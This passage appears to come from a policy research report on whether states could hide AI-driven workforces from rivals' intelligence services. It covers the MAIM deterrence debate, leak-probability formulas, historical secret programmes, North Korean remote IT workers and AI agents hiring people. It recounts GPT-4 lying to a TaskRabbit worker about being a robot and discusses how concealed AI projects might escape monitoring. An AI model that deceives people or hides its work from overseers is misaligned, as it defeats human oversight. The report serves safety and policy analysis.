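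Hendrycks and Khoja concede more than they refute on observability. Arnold had argued that poor visibility could cause a war, and Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, had raised the risk of premature attacks based on bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that both problems make conflict more likely, but say they come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. This is a fair defence of MAIM when the alternative is an uncontrolled race, but they still accept that a rival might not find a hidden AI workforce. They also leave Arnold's points about algorithms and the number of developers largely unanswered.

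Hendrycks and Khoja's defence of vague red lines conflates uncertainty about how a state would respond to an act with uncertainty about whether the act has happened. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they have never said exactly how destructive, and no rival seems eager to test the limit. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that deterrence can work without precise limits. In that example, though, only the response is uncertain. Everyone would know that the power had gone off, whereas a recursion could be under way without the other side knowing. Hendrycks and Khoja do accept that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would be useless, and they expect continuing talks between governments to make the limits clearer.

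David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could finish in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, which would leave plenty of time. Under the formula for time to detection, a 90% chance of detection requires an rt of about 2.3, where rt is the rate of findings multiplied by the time available. Watchers would therefore need a rate of 2.3 findings a year if the recursion took a year, about 7 if it took four months and about 120 if it took a week. These rates allow no extra time to respond. Ordinary spying might manage the lowest rate, but the highest would take something close to continuous monitoring from inside the data centre.

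The critics had also asked why the threat of sabotage would stop a state that believed it was about to win everything. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that doing this while refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Heavy protection would be a sign, but an ambiguous one, because any AI company has an innocent reason to guard its buildings better after the arrest at OpenAI. Wildeford and Delaney also suggest that the United States could deliberately make its AI development hard to understand, as a defence against sabotage. A rival could not easily distinguish that policy from a bid for dominance.

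MIRI's sharpest objection is that the plan for inspections in *Superintelligence Strategy* is circular. The paper proposes using the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but the threat applies to a red line that a state could monitor only if it already had them. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states will not adopt verification without a strong reason, and that deterrence supplies one. That explains why a state might want inspections, but not how it would make a credible threat before it had them. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. Hendrycks and Khoja also allow for earlier red lines, if a recursion turns out to come too late to serve as a warning. MIRI acknowledges that an earlier line would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

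The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Hendrycks and Khoja want spying to lead to verification, and their critics want verification before anyone relies on threats. They still disagree about how much a state could see until verification is in place, which depends on several questions of fact.

### The questions on which the views part

Spies get much of their access to AI companies through lax security and human sources. If AI took over AI research, most of the researchers a spy could recruit would be gone. Foreign services would still have access if a few dozen people are almost as likely to leak a secret as thousands. But if leaks depend mainly on headcount, those services would lose their best sources just as the project became dangerous.

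**Can the workers be dispersed?** Hendrycks and Khoja's argument assumes that AI development will stay concentrated in huge data centres. Wildeford and Delaney think advances in distributed computing could change that. A comment defending MAIM under their article suggests that states might agree to keep their computing centralised for stability, but someone would have to check that they did. The same issue arises with human workers, whom an employer can house in one guarded town or leave in their own homes.

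**Can the hardware be hidden?** Satellites can already track large data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that anyone could easily bury one to protect it from attack, but Wildeford and Delaney think underground sites are possible. A fleet that needs a megawatt is far easier to conceal than one that needs a gigawatt.

Satellite images would do little to expose a known company's hidden AI workforce, because the secret is what the agents are doing. Rehman warns that important military technology could develop without even the American government knowing. A foreign intelligence service with access to the company's internal messages might learn of it before Washington did.

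**Do robots need a visible build-up?** *Superintelligence Strategy* warns of weapons such as new drones and missile defences, which somebody has to manufacture. If an army of robots also needs conspicuous factories and supplies, watchers who missed the AI workforce that designed it would get a second chance to detect the project. MIRI's example of a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal would give them no second chance, because it needs no factory.

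## How well states have hidden large workforces of people

Historical cases can help show whether a small group keeps a secret much better than a large one. States have put tens of thousands of people to work on secret projects, and historians, inspectors and defectors have since described how those projects became known.

### The Manhattan Project

Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, takes his figures from a once-secret report on the project's personnel. The project's contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak in June 1944, less than two years after the work began in earnest. Many more passed through, because turnover was high. Among construction workers at Hanford, in Washington State, it averaged 20% a month. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, or one American in 250. More than 350,000 of them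 must have left before the war ended, and they could have told others what they had seen.

Few Manhattan Project workers could have revealed much, because only project officials and top scientists knew what the project was for, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight*. When Bill Wilcox, who worked at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, asked at his job interview what he would be doing, he learned only that it was secret. According to Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?*, Oak Ridge had 75,000 residents and Hanford 50,000 by the end of the war, though neither town appeared on maps. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, employed a couple of thousand people at most.

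The government also kept the project's purpose secret from politicians. As a senator in 1943, Harry Truman began asking about the project's spending, and the Secretary of War persuaded him to stop. Truman learned what the money was for only when he became president in April 1945, and the public learned in August, when he announced the bombing of Hiroshima. The government had kept the secret from the public for about three years before choosing to reveal it.

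The Manhattan Project's secrecy worked much worse against the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin about it. At least three people at Los Alamos (Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass) later passed information to Soviet intelligence. Keeping the workers at Oak Ridge ignorant did not prevent this, because the spies were among the people who had to know.

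### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union hid a smaller workforce, in its biological weapons programme, for much longer. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, dates a massive expansion of the programme to the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons. Britain's draft of the treaty provided for on-site inspections, but Soviet and American negotiators removed them. The whole programme became illegal when the treaty came into force in 1975.

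Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that the Soviet leadership set up in 1973 and 1974. Davis (1999) estimates in *Nuclear blindness* that it employed at least 50,000 people at its height, and that the Defence Ministry's own biological sites probably employed another 15,000. Biopreparat had 52 sites, some of them only workshops or garages, and civilian biotechnology never made up much more than 15% of the work at any of them. So the organisation and its buildings were public, but the state hid what most of the staff did.

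The first strong clue came from an accident in spring 1979, when workers at a military anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives the Soviet count as 96 cases and 66 deaths. The true toll is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat.

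News of the outbreak reached the West that autumn and stunned intelligence analysts, who had not noticed any sign that the Soviet Union was making such weapons, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. Until the press reports appeared, nobody had known what to look for. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how American agencies then went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the plant.

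After the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, US analysts disagreed about whether the city had an active weapons programme. The State Department's Carter-era *Intelligence Assessment* records that an interagency committee saw a "high probability" of one. The department's representatives accepted that weapons stocks were involved in the accident, but saw too little evidence that production was continuing. Public proof of the cause took until 1994, when *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues) showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the plant to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died further along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak.

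None of this revealed how large the programme was. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes in Leningrad, revealed its size after he defected to Britain in October 1989, when the expanded programme was almost 18 years old. Davis, who had worked on the case in British defence intelligence, blames Western governments for much of the delay. After the United States gave up its own biological weapons in 1969, these governments closed intelligence desks and moved or retired the people who understood the subject. In 1979 a senior British official still called the threat "nebulous". Davis has an interest in blaming policymakers rather than analysts, but his account fits the surprise over Sverdlovsk.

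The programme continued after the American and British governments learned of it. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 when American and British leaders or officials pressed the Soviet leadership to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev told them it did not exist, although Politburo documents show he knew it did. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Biopreparat's former deputy director, Kanatjan Alibekov (later Ken Alibek), defected the same year, and the American and British governments were soon confident enough to say publicly that the work was continuing. Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to visitors, then let the talks lapse. Three of those laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014.

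### Iraq, Iran and Xinjiang

Iraq hid a uranium enrichment programme from inspectors who visited the country regularly. The government began the programme after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and published estimates of the programme's staff range from several thousand to more than 20,000. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, inspected the material Iraq had declared but in practice did not search for undeclared sites. One of Iraq's enrichment methods used calutrons, large electromagnetic machines like those that had enriched uranium at Oak Ridge. Western analysts thought the method obsolete and were not looking for it.

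When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two Iraqi nuclear sites on their target list. According to the Gulf War Air Power Survey, an official American study, inspectors later found more than twenty. They were able to do so because Iraq had lost the war and had to let them in almost anywhere, and because a defector told them about the calutrons, machines used to enrich uranium. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying the calutrons away, and in July Iraq admitted to the programme. The episode persuaded governments to give inspectors wider powers in other countries. The programme had stayed hidden for about ten years, and would probably have stayed hidden longer without the war.

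Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom, had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. Nobody has published a reliable count of the people who built or staffed it, but it would have needed far fewer than Biopreparat did. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 21 September 2009. Four days later the American, British and French leaders announced it publicly, and American officials said they had been watching the site for years. Satellite images, which can show tunnelling but not always its purpose, later led the IAEA to conclude that construction had taken place between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Fordow was therefore hidden from the inspectors and the public for several years, but from Western intelligence services for much less time.

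China was less successful at hiding the detention camps that it began to fill in Xinjiang in 2017. Researchers estimated that the camps held around a million people. The detainees were prisoners, but local governments also had to find builders, guards and teachers for the camps. In May 2018, the researcher Adrian Zenz published findings from 73 official notices inviting bids to build or equip camps. Shawn Zhang, a law student in Canada, looked up addresses from such notices in commercial satellite images, which showed walls and watchtowers. In 2020, journalists at BuzzFeed News used satellite images to identify more than 260 compounds built since 2017.

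In August 2018, Chinese officials denied that the camps existed as critics described them, but by October they were defending them as vocational training centres. Families and exiles had known about the detentions since the first year. The notices and images gave outsiders evidence they could check without witnesses or access to Xinjiang. Detection came quickly, but it failed to prevent much of the harm because the camps kept operating after the world knew about them.

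### Grimes's formula for leaks

Grimes tried to put a number on how quickly people give a secret away. He assumes that everyone in a conspiracy wants to keep it hidden, that each person has the same small chance p of leaking it in a given year, and that a single leak exposes everything. If N people are involved, the chance that nobody leaks in a year is (1 − p)ᴺ. He takes the remaining chance, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, as the average number of leaks a year. Used as the rate r in the formula for time to detection, this average gives the chance L that the secret is out within t years:

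L = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]).

Suppose p is 4 in a million. With 100,000 people, the term in square brackets is 0.33. Multiplying it by five years gives 1.65, so L, the chance of exposure, is 81%. With 100 people, the term is 0.0004, and L after five years is 0.2%. Cutting the number of people by a factor of a thousand therefore cuts the chance of exposure about 400-fold.

Grimes estimated the leak rate, p, from three American scandals. For each, he assumed the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time the story came out, then solved the formula for p.

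- PRISM was a programme of internet surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden revealed. With 30,000 people and six years, p is 4.09 in a million.
- In the Tuskegee study, government doctors withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. With 6,700 people and 25 years, p is 4.20 in a million.
- FBI laboratory staff gave misleading forensic evidence in court. With 500 people and six years, p is 245 in a million.

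He used the lowest of the three to be generous to the conspirators. The near agreement of the first two is weak evidence, because the numbers of people are guesses. The 30,000 is the NSA's entire staff, and the figure for Tuskegee comes from the modern size of the whole Public Health Service officer corps. *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) points out that only hundreds of people, or even tens, may have known about PRISM. If 300 did, the same calculation gives a leak rate a hundred times higher.

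The figure of 4 in a million is roughly the leak rate per employee of a large organisation, where most employees know nothing about the secret, so a group of 100 people who all know it could easily leak at a much higher rate per person. The table shows the chance of exposure within five years at Grimes's lowest rate, rounded to 4 in a million, and at his highest.

| People involved | 4 in a million a year | 245 in a million a year |
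|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 81% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 11% |

The small group is much safer at either rate, but an 11% chance of exposure would matter to someone planning a secret project, while a 0.2% chance hardly would.

The formula also caps the leak rate for very large groups. The term in square brackets is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, and the formula allows at most one leak a year on average even if millions of people are involved. Grimes (2021), *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, uses the same leak rate but counts in weeks, which raises the cap to one leak a week. In the 2016 paper, 714,000 drug company employees take 3.17 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. In the 2021 paper, 886,640 take 45 weeks, and most of that difference comes from the switch to weeks. Using pN as the leak rate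 removes the cap, which gives 86% instead of 81% for the 100,000 people and makes no difference for 100 people.

### The correction, and workers who leave

The original paper contained a plainer mistake. Grimes also wanted to cover conspiracies whose members die or drop out, so he let N change over time. But he then used the number of people left at the end as if it had applied from the start. His curves for the chance of exposure rose and later fell, which would mean that a secret could come out and then become secret again. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, pointed out the error within days of publication. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk over the whole period:

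L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ [1 − (1 − p)^N(s)] ds),

where N(s) is the number of people involved at time s. When N is constant this reduces to the first formula, so the comparison between 100,000 people and 100 stands.

The correction matters for a project that replaces its staff with AI agents partway through. Suppose 100,000 people work on it for one year, after which agents take over and only 100 people remain for the next four. The uncorrected formula gives a 0.2% chance of exposure over the five years, because it treats the project as if it had only 100 people throughout. The corrected one gives 28%, assuming that the people who left never leak. But they still remember what they did, and if they remain as likely to leak as before, the chance rises to 81%, so automation protects a secret best when the project uses agents from the start instead of hiring people.

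The risk of a leak also depends on which people the agents replace. Most workers on the Manhattan Project had no secret to leak. If machines had done all the construction at Hanford and all the routine work at Oak Ridge, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, would have had far fewer people to house and feed but almost as many potential informants, because those were mainly the scientists and officials. Cutting staff from 100,000 to 100 may therefore cut the number of informed people only from a few thousand to 100, which would reduce the chance of a leak by much less than the staff numbers suggest. An employer whose agents also did the research would reduce the risk further, but almost all its remaining staff would understand the project, and any one of them could give a nearly complete account of it.

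### How the formula compares with the record

The Soviet programme lasted much longer than the formula predicts. With 65,000 people and the lowest leak rate, the chance of exposure within 18 years is about 98%. The workforce was smaller in the early years, but even if it averaged half that size, the chance is 89%. A single programme that stayed secret despite those odds would not refute the formula. It is also unclear whether this one did stay secret, because news of the Sverdlovsk outbreak leaked after almost eight years. Whether that leak counts as exposure depends on whether the secret was the accident, the weapons or the organisation behind them. Grimes assumes that one leak exposes everything, so the formula does not account for a leak that convinces only some analysts.

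At Los Alamos, by contrast, the formula underestimates the chance of a leak. For 2,000 people over three years, the lowest rate gives a 2% chance of at least one leak. But at least three people there were passing secrets to the Soviet Union, or about 500 per million people per year, more than a hundred times the lowest rate. Grimes's three scandals became public because somebody wanted the public to know, whereas a spy tells one foreign government and has good reason to keep the secret from everyone else. A rate based on whistleblowers is therefore a poor guide to how soon a rival will find out.

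Another problem is that the model treats all members alike. Pasechnik, who ran an institute, could reveal far more than a laboratory cleaner could. Even the scandals used to estimate the leak rate do not quite fit the model. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) discusses the philosopher M Dentith's objection that none of the three people who exposed those scandals was a conspirator. Frederic Whitehurst reported misconduct in an FBI laboratory but had taken no part in it. Peter Buxtun worked for the health service and found out about the Tuskegee study, whose results doctors had been publishing in medical journals. Hagen replies that all three were still insiders of the institutions concerned. This rescues part of the model, but the model must then count everyone in a position to find out, and nobody knows how to do that. In a company with a hidden AI workforce, that group might include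 an engineer who happens to open a log file that reveals it.

Grimes acknowledges that his model leaves out discovery by outsiders, but outsiders and physical traces played a large part in exposing the cases above. A missing filter led to the first evidence from Sverdlovsk, and satellites photographed Fordow and the camps in Xinjiang. Local officials in Xinjiang published the tenders because they needed contractors. A state with only 100 trusted people would still leave these traces if it had to dig the tunnel or run the plant.

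### The secrets that held

All these cases are known today, and studying only known cases tends to make secrets look harder to keep than they are. Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, notes that nobody can give an example of a conspiracy that is still secret. Without knowing how many of these exist, nobody can calculate what fraction of conspiracies fail. Grimes accepts that using exposed cases might make his leak rate too high, but thinks his high headcounts more than make up for it. He may be right, but he can't measure either effect.

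Studying only the secret programmes that were exposed can make such programmes seem more careless than they are. Suppose states start 100 secret programmes. Fifty are careless, with an exposure rate of 0.2 per year, and fifty are careful, with a rate of 0.01. After ten years, about 43 of the careless programmes and 5 of the careful ones have been exposed. A historian who studies only those 48 would conclude that about 90% of secret programmes are careless, when the true share is half.

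The dates of exposure would mislead the historian too. Careful programmes would last 100 years on average if nothing else ended them, and careless ones five. But among the programmes that came to light, the careful ones did so after 4.9 years on average and the careless ones after 3.4, because the sample includes only the careful programmes that were unlucky early on. Grimes's method has the same problem, since it starts from the time that each known scandal took to come out.

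Some secrets come out only after they have stopped mattering, and these give some idea of the cases the sample usually lacks. Around 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, where Britain read German codes during the Second World War. Most of the British public first heard about it in 1974, almost thirty years after the war. At the lowest leak rate, the formula gives about a two-in-three chance that 10,000 people would have let the secret out by then. As with Los Alamos, though, Soviet intelligence had known much earlier, through John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park.

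Coady adds that a conspiracy can be exposed without failing, because it needs to stay secret only until it has achieved its aim. By that standard the Manhattan Project succeeded against Japan, and the leaks to Moscow did not affect the use of the bomb in 1945. Biopreparat had years to develop weapons before Pasechnik left, and foreign pressure never forced the Soviet Union to give up its stocks while they might have been useful in a war. The eventual exposure of either programme is therefore poor evidence of whether monitoring worked.

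A search that finds nothing is just as hard to learn from. Around 1970 an American double agent falsely told the Soviet Union that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons programme. Washington stopped spreading the story in 1971. Soviet intelligence never found such a programme, yet Davis reports that Moscow did not believe the Americans would be foolish enough to give up these weapons. (Leitenberg concludes from interviews with Soviet officials that the planted story did not influence the Soviet decision to break the treaty.) American intelligence made the same error about Iraq. Having missed a real nuclear programme there before 1991, it judged in 2002 that Iraq was rebuilding one, but searchers found none after the 2003 invasion.

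A search that finds nothing is more reassuring if it was likely to find a hidden programme that existed. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has a hidden programme, and that a search would find a real one half the time. If the search finds nothing, the analyst should lower the estimate only to about 5%. If the search would have found a real programme nine times in ten, the estimate should fall to about 1%. The inspectors who visited Iraq in the 1980s looked at the sites Iraq had declared, so their clean reports should have barely changed estimates of whether it had a hidden programme.

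## Hidden workers in the open labour market

Secret state programmes kept many of their workers in closed towns and guarded institutes. An actor can also hide workers by spreading them among ordinary employers, where each one looks like any other member of staff. Large workforces of this kind operate today. Governments and journalists know roughly how they work, but usually can't tell which people belong to them.

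### North Korea's workers abroad

North Korea sends people abroad to earn foreign currency, part of which pays for nuclear weapons and missiles. In 2017 the UN Security Council ordered other countries to send these workers home by the end of 2019. Eleven governments now monitor the sanctions as the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Their report *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans still work in at least 17 countries, and that they earned $450 million to $800 million in 2025. Nearly all are in China and Russia. Some build military drones in Russian factories, and the Russian government has disguised workers as students by giving them student visas.

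A much smaller group works in information technology, using false identities to get remote jobs with companies in the United States, Europe and elsewhere while living in China, Russia or North Korea. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) estimates that in early 2025 there were 1,000 to 2,000 of these workers outside North Korea and 450 to 1,200 inside it. Two years earlier, a UN panel had estimated 3,000 to 10,000 outside the country. Some workers had since gone home, but the team also says the wide range shows how hard they are to count.

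Tom's Hardware's *North Korean fake IT army of 100,000* gives a much larger figure of 100,000 IT workers, who together earn about $500 million a year. That would be $5,000 each a year, but the monitoring team puts average earnings at about $10,000 a month. The 100,000 figure probably comes from a count of all North Korean workers abroad. Anadolu Agency's *Farklı ülkelerde gizlice uzaktan çalışan Kuzey Koreli bilişimciler* cites a March 2024 UN report that counts more than 100,000 people in about 40 countries, including tailors, builders and restaurant staff.

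The official estimates of revenue and headcount don't match well. The monitoring team estimates that IT workers earned $350 million to $800 million in 2024, and the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* gives nearly $800 million. If each worker earned $10,000 a month, the lower sum would require about 2,900 workers and the higher one about 6,700. The team counted at most 3,200 in early 2025. It calls that count conservative, so there may well be several thousand workers whom nobody has located, though the revenue estimates could also be too high.

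### What exposed the IT workers

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the American government published its first joint warning about the scheme in May 2022. Knowing about the scheme did not make it easy to find the people in it. Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026) describes an indictment in Ohio that alleges a fraud against more than 70 companies from 2019 to about July 2025. If the charges are true, that group kept operating for about three years after the warning.

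Investigators have often found the workers through their American helpers. An employer posts a laptop to what it believes is the new employee's home, and a helper there keeps it running while the real worker controls it from abroad. Volz reports in *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream* that one helper may look after dozens or even hundreds of laptops, known as a laptop farm. Because laptops from many employers are kept at a few addresses, a single search can expose many workers even if none of their employers had noticed anything wrong.

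In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states. In September 2026 the FBI searched more than 40 in Texas alone. The scheme may have grown in between, or the FBI may have become better at finding it. The security company CrowdStrike, which helped with the Texas operation, told Volz that it had identified an average of two new cases a day that month and was probably seeing only a small part of the problem.

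The helpers have also been the easiest to prosecute, because they live within reach of American courts. Christina Chapman of Arizona received 102 months in prison for helping workers get jobs at more than 300 companies. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) puts the proceeds at more than $17 million. The Hacker News' *Five Plead Guilty in U.S. for Helping North Korean IT Workers* (2025) covers cases involving more than 136 companies and $2.2 million. One defendant was a serving American soldier, and another managed as many as 871 borrowed or stolen identities. In April 2026 two New Jersey men received sentences of nine and nearly eight years for a scheme that brought in more than $5 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*.

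With the $3 million in the Ohio indictment, these cases total about $27 million over several years, or 8% of the lowest estimate of what IT workers earned in 2024 alone. ITPro's *US charges 14 members of North Korean IT worker scam* describes a larger case, against 14 North Koreans accused of earning $88 million in six years. With that case, the total is still only a third of the 2024 estimate.

Employers catch some of these workers themselves. Amazon's security chief said in December 2025 that the company had rejected 1,800 suspected North Korean applications since April 2024. The security-training company KnowBe4 discovered in July 2024 that it had hired a North Korean worker, because his new laptop began loading malicious software as soon as it arrived. Other workers reveal themselves by trying to extort employers who have fired them. Employers are much less likely to notice a worker who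 does the job competently and makes no threats.

Tracing payments has revealed more about where the money goes. SC Media's *North Korea’s IT worker scheme funds Russia’s war effort, report finds* (2026) reports that the security company DTEX traced $1.97 million to a sanctioned North Korean defence company, and that leaked chat logs and data from a payment server supported its findings. But traced payments do not show the whole network. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) makes this criticism of the monitoring team's case studies, which leave governments unable to tell which middlemen the scheme could not replace.

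Few of the workers come forward. The Korea Times' *Up to 100,000 NK workers sent abroad* (2026) explains that North Korean officials control the workers' movements and contacts, and that anyone who defects puts relatives at home at risk of reprisals. Grimes's estimate of how often people leak comes from American institutions, where whistleblowers risked much less, so it would probably overstate the chance of a leak in this case.

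### How AI changes the scheme

The eleven governments warned in July 2026 that North Korean IT workers were using AI to obscure their identities, according to The Straits Times' *US, allies issue alert to companies over North Korea IT workers*. The workers use AI tools to produce photographs and CVs, to get through video interviews, and to do much of the work. Tom's Hardware, summarising research by IBM and the security company Flare, describes workers who translate each task they receive, give it to a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, and hand in the result.

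Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some North Korean workers using Claude seemed unable to write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. North Korea used to train such workers for years, which limited how many it could send. If a chatbot can supply most of the skill, the state can recruit from a much larger pool, and each person can hold more jobs at once. The number of fraudulent jobs investigators find would then be a poorer guide to the size of the workforce. The scheme still needs people to receive laptops and prove identities, and according to the FBI, it pays Westerners for a growing range of such tasks. AI has so far done more to replace the programmers than these helpers, and the helpers are the most likely to be caught.

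### Scam compounds in Southeast Asia

Criminal groups in Southeast Asia hold far more people than North Korea employs in IT. They advertise well-paid office jobs, confiscate recruits' passports, and force them to defraud strangers online with fake romances and investments. In August 2023 the UN human rights office cited credible estimates that at least 120,000 people might be held in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia. The combined total is well above the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. The figures are rough, partly because the scam compounds also employ people who came willingly.

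People who got out provided much of the early evidence. In August 2022 about 40 Vietnamese workers fled a casino in Cambodia and swam across a river to Vietnam. Families elsewhere went to the police or the press after receiving ransom demands. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that digital wallets used to collect ransoms for people in KK Park, a large compound in Myanmar, had also received money from scams.

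The buildings are easy to see from above. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute used satellite images to count compounds on Myanmar's border with Thailand, and reported in 2025 that the number had risen from 11 to 27 since the military coup of 2021. By then, anyone could look at KK Park online. The compounds kept growing in plain view, so a failure to detect them doesn't explain their survival.

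The scam compounds survived mainly because the people best placed to close them were unable or unwilling. Armed groups that control parts of Myanmar's border earn money from the compounds, and the central government has little authority there. In Cambodia, Amnesty International identified 53 compounds in 2025 and found that at more than two-thirds of them, the police had either not investigated or had intervened without stopping the abuse. Thailand cut off electricity, fuel and internet connections to several border areas in February 2025, after the kidnapping of a Chinese actor frightened tourists away. Armed groups then released about 7,000 people, but the remaining operators switched to generators and satellite internet. Myanmar's army raided KK Park that October, more than two years after the UN estimate.

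Financial measures reach some people whom local police do not. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group, with running forced-labour scam compounds, and moved to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin. The same month, the American government cut the Cambodian payment group Huione off from the American financial system. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found that North Koreans in Cambodia had also used Huione to move stolen cryptocurrency, so cutting it off disrupted two operations.

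The North Korean case has the same gap between finding workers and stopping them. In 2024 one of the monitoring governments told China about four teams of IT workers on its territory. China has not indicated that it acted on this, although it sent home other groups of North Korean workers that year.

The chance of stopping an operation is the chance of detecting it multiplied by the chance that somebody then acts effectively. If those chances are 95% and 20%, the operation has a 19% chance of being stopped. Perfect detection would raise that to only 20%, whereas doubling the chance of effective action would raise it to 38%. Better satellite images would now do very little to stop the scam compounds. Better detection would help a good deal more with the IT workers, because an American employer can dismiss them the same day it discovers them.

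### People hired by AI agents

An AI agent has no body, so it has to find a person to collect, photograph or sign things for it. OpenAI described an early example in its March 2023 safety report on GPT-4. During a test, the model asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot, the model answered that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher operated the website for the model, so the test showed that the model could deceive a worker, but not that it could hire one unaided.

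RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents find and book people directly. Within weeks its operators claimed hundreds of thousands of sign-ups, but people offering to work greatly outnumbered the tasks. Reece Rogers, a reporter for *Wired*, offered his services there for as little as $5 an hour and received no bookings. When he applied for advertised tasks instead, several were publicity for AI companies, such as delivering flowers to Anthropic's office with a start-up's message attached. He earned nothing in two days. Some people have been paid through the site, but the sign-ups don't show how many found work, and tasks set by a company's marketing staff don't show that agents needed workers.

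A shop in San Francisco is a better example of an agent acting as an employer. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened it in 2026 and put an agent called Luna in charge. Luna advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by telephone and chose whom to hire. Andon Labs remained the legal employer and told the public what it was doing. An agent can therefore recruit people for ordinary work, at least with a company behind it to sign the contracts and pay the wages. None of these examples involved a large workforce or stayed secret for long.

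### The unwitting worker

Someone hired by an agent may not know who wants the work done or why. An unwitting worker does a harmless-looking piece of a task without knowing what the whole is for, as most people at Oak Ridge did. Several layers of people in North Korea's scheme may know only part of it. The companies that pay the salaries are unwitting employers. According to Volz, the North Koreans increasingly use subcontractors in countries such as Pakistan and Nigeria. The IBM and Flare research found that even some recruiters might not understand the full extent of the fraud.

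As on the Manhattan Project, workers who don't know the secret can't leak it, but they don't always stay ignorant. A CrowdStrike executive told Volz that the American helpers start with what looks like easy money, then are asked to do more until they are too involved to get out. By then they have probably guessed enough to be useful to an investigator.

Unwitting workers are also unlikely to keep quiet after something goes wrong. In February 2017 two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. They said they thought they were taking part in a prank for a television show. Because neither expected to need an escape plan, Malaysian police arrested both within three days, and the women could describe the men who had hired them. Four North Korean suspects had left the country by then. Deceiving the women had lowered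 the risk that they would warn anyone before the attack, but it also left them with no reason to protect the organisers afterwards.

Keeping workers ignorant also makes them less productive. In his lecture *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled young technicians who ran calculations for the atomic bomb without knowing what the numbers meant. They had completed three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them the purpose, they began improving the methods themselves and completed nine problems in three months. Feynman told this story three decades later, and other changes may have contributed, but his explanation is plausible because people who know what a calculation is for can spot mistakes and find shortcuts.

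Somebody also has to divide the work and combine the results. Suppose an organiser splits 10,000 hours of labour into 20,000 half-hour tasks. If each task takes ten minutes to describe and check, that adds more than 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work for one person. Smaller tasks reveal less to each worker but increase this overhead. AI agents could write the instructions and check the results for much less money, and they would replace human supervisors who would otherwise have understood the plan.

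The website used to hire the workers would have all the messages and payments in one place, even if a thousand strangers each held a piece of the project that meant nothing on its own. An investigator who suspects one task can ask the website's operator what else the same customer ordered. The organiser could use several websites, but each would then hold part of the evidence, and the agents would have to keep their own record of how the pieces fit together.

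## Whether the chips and power for an AI workforce can be hidden

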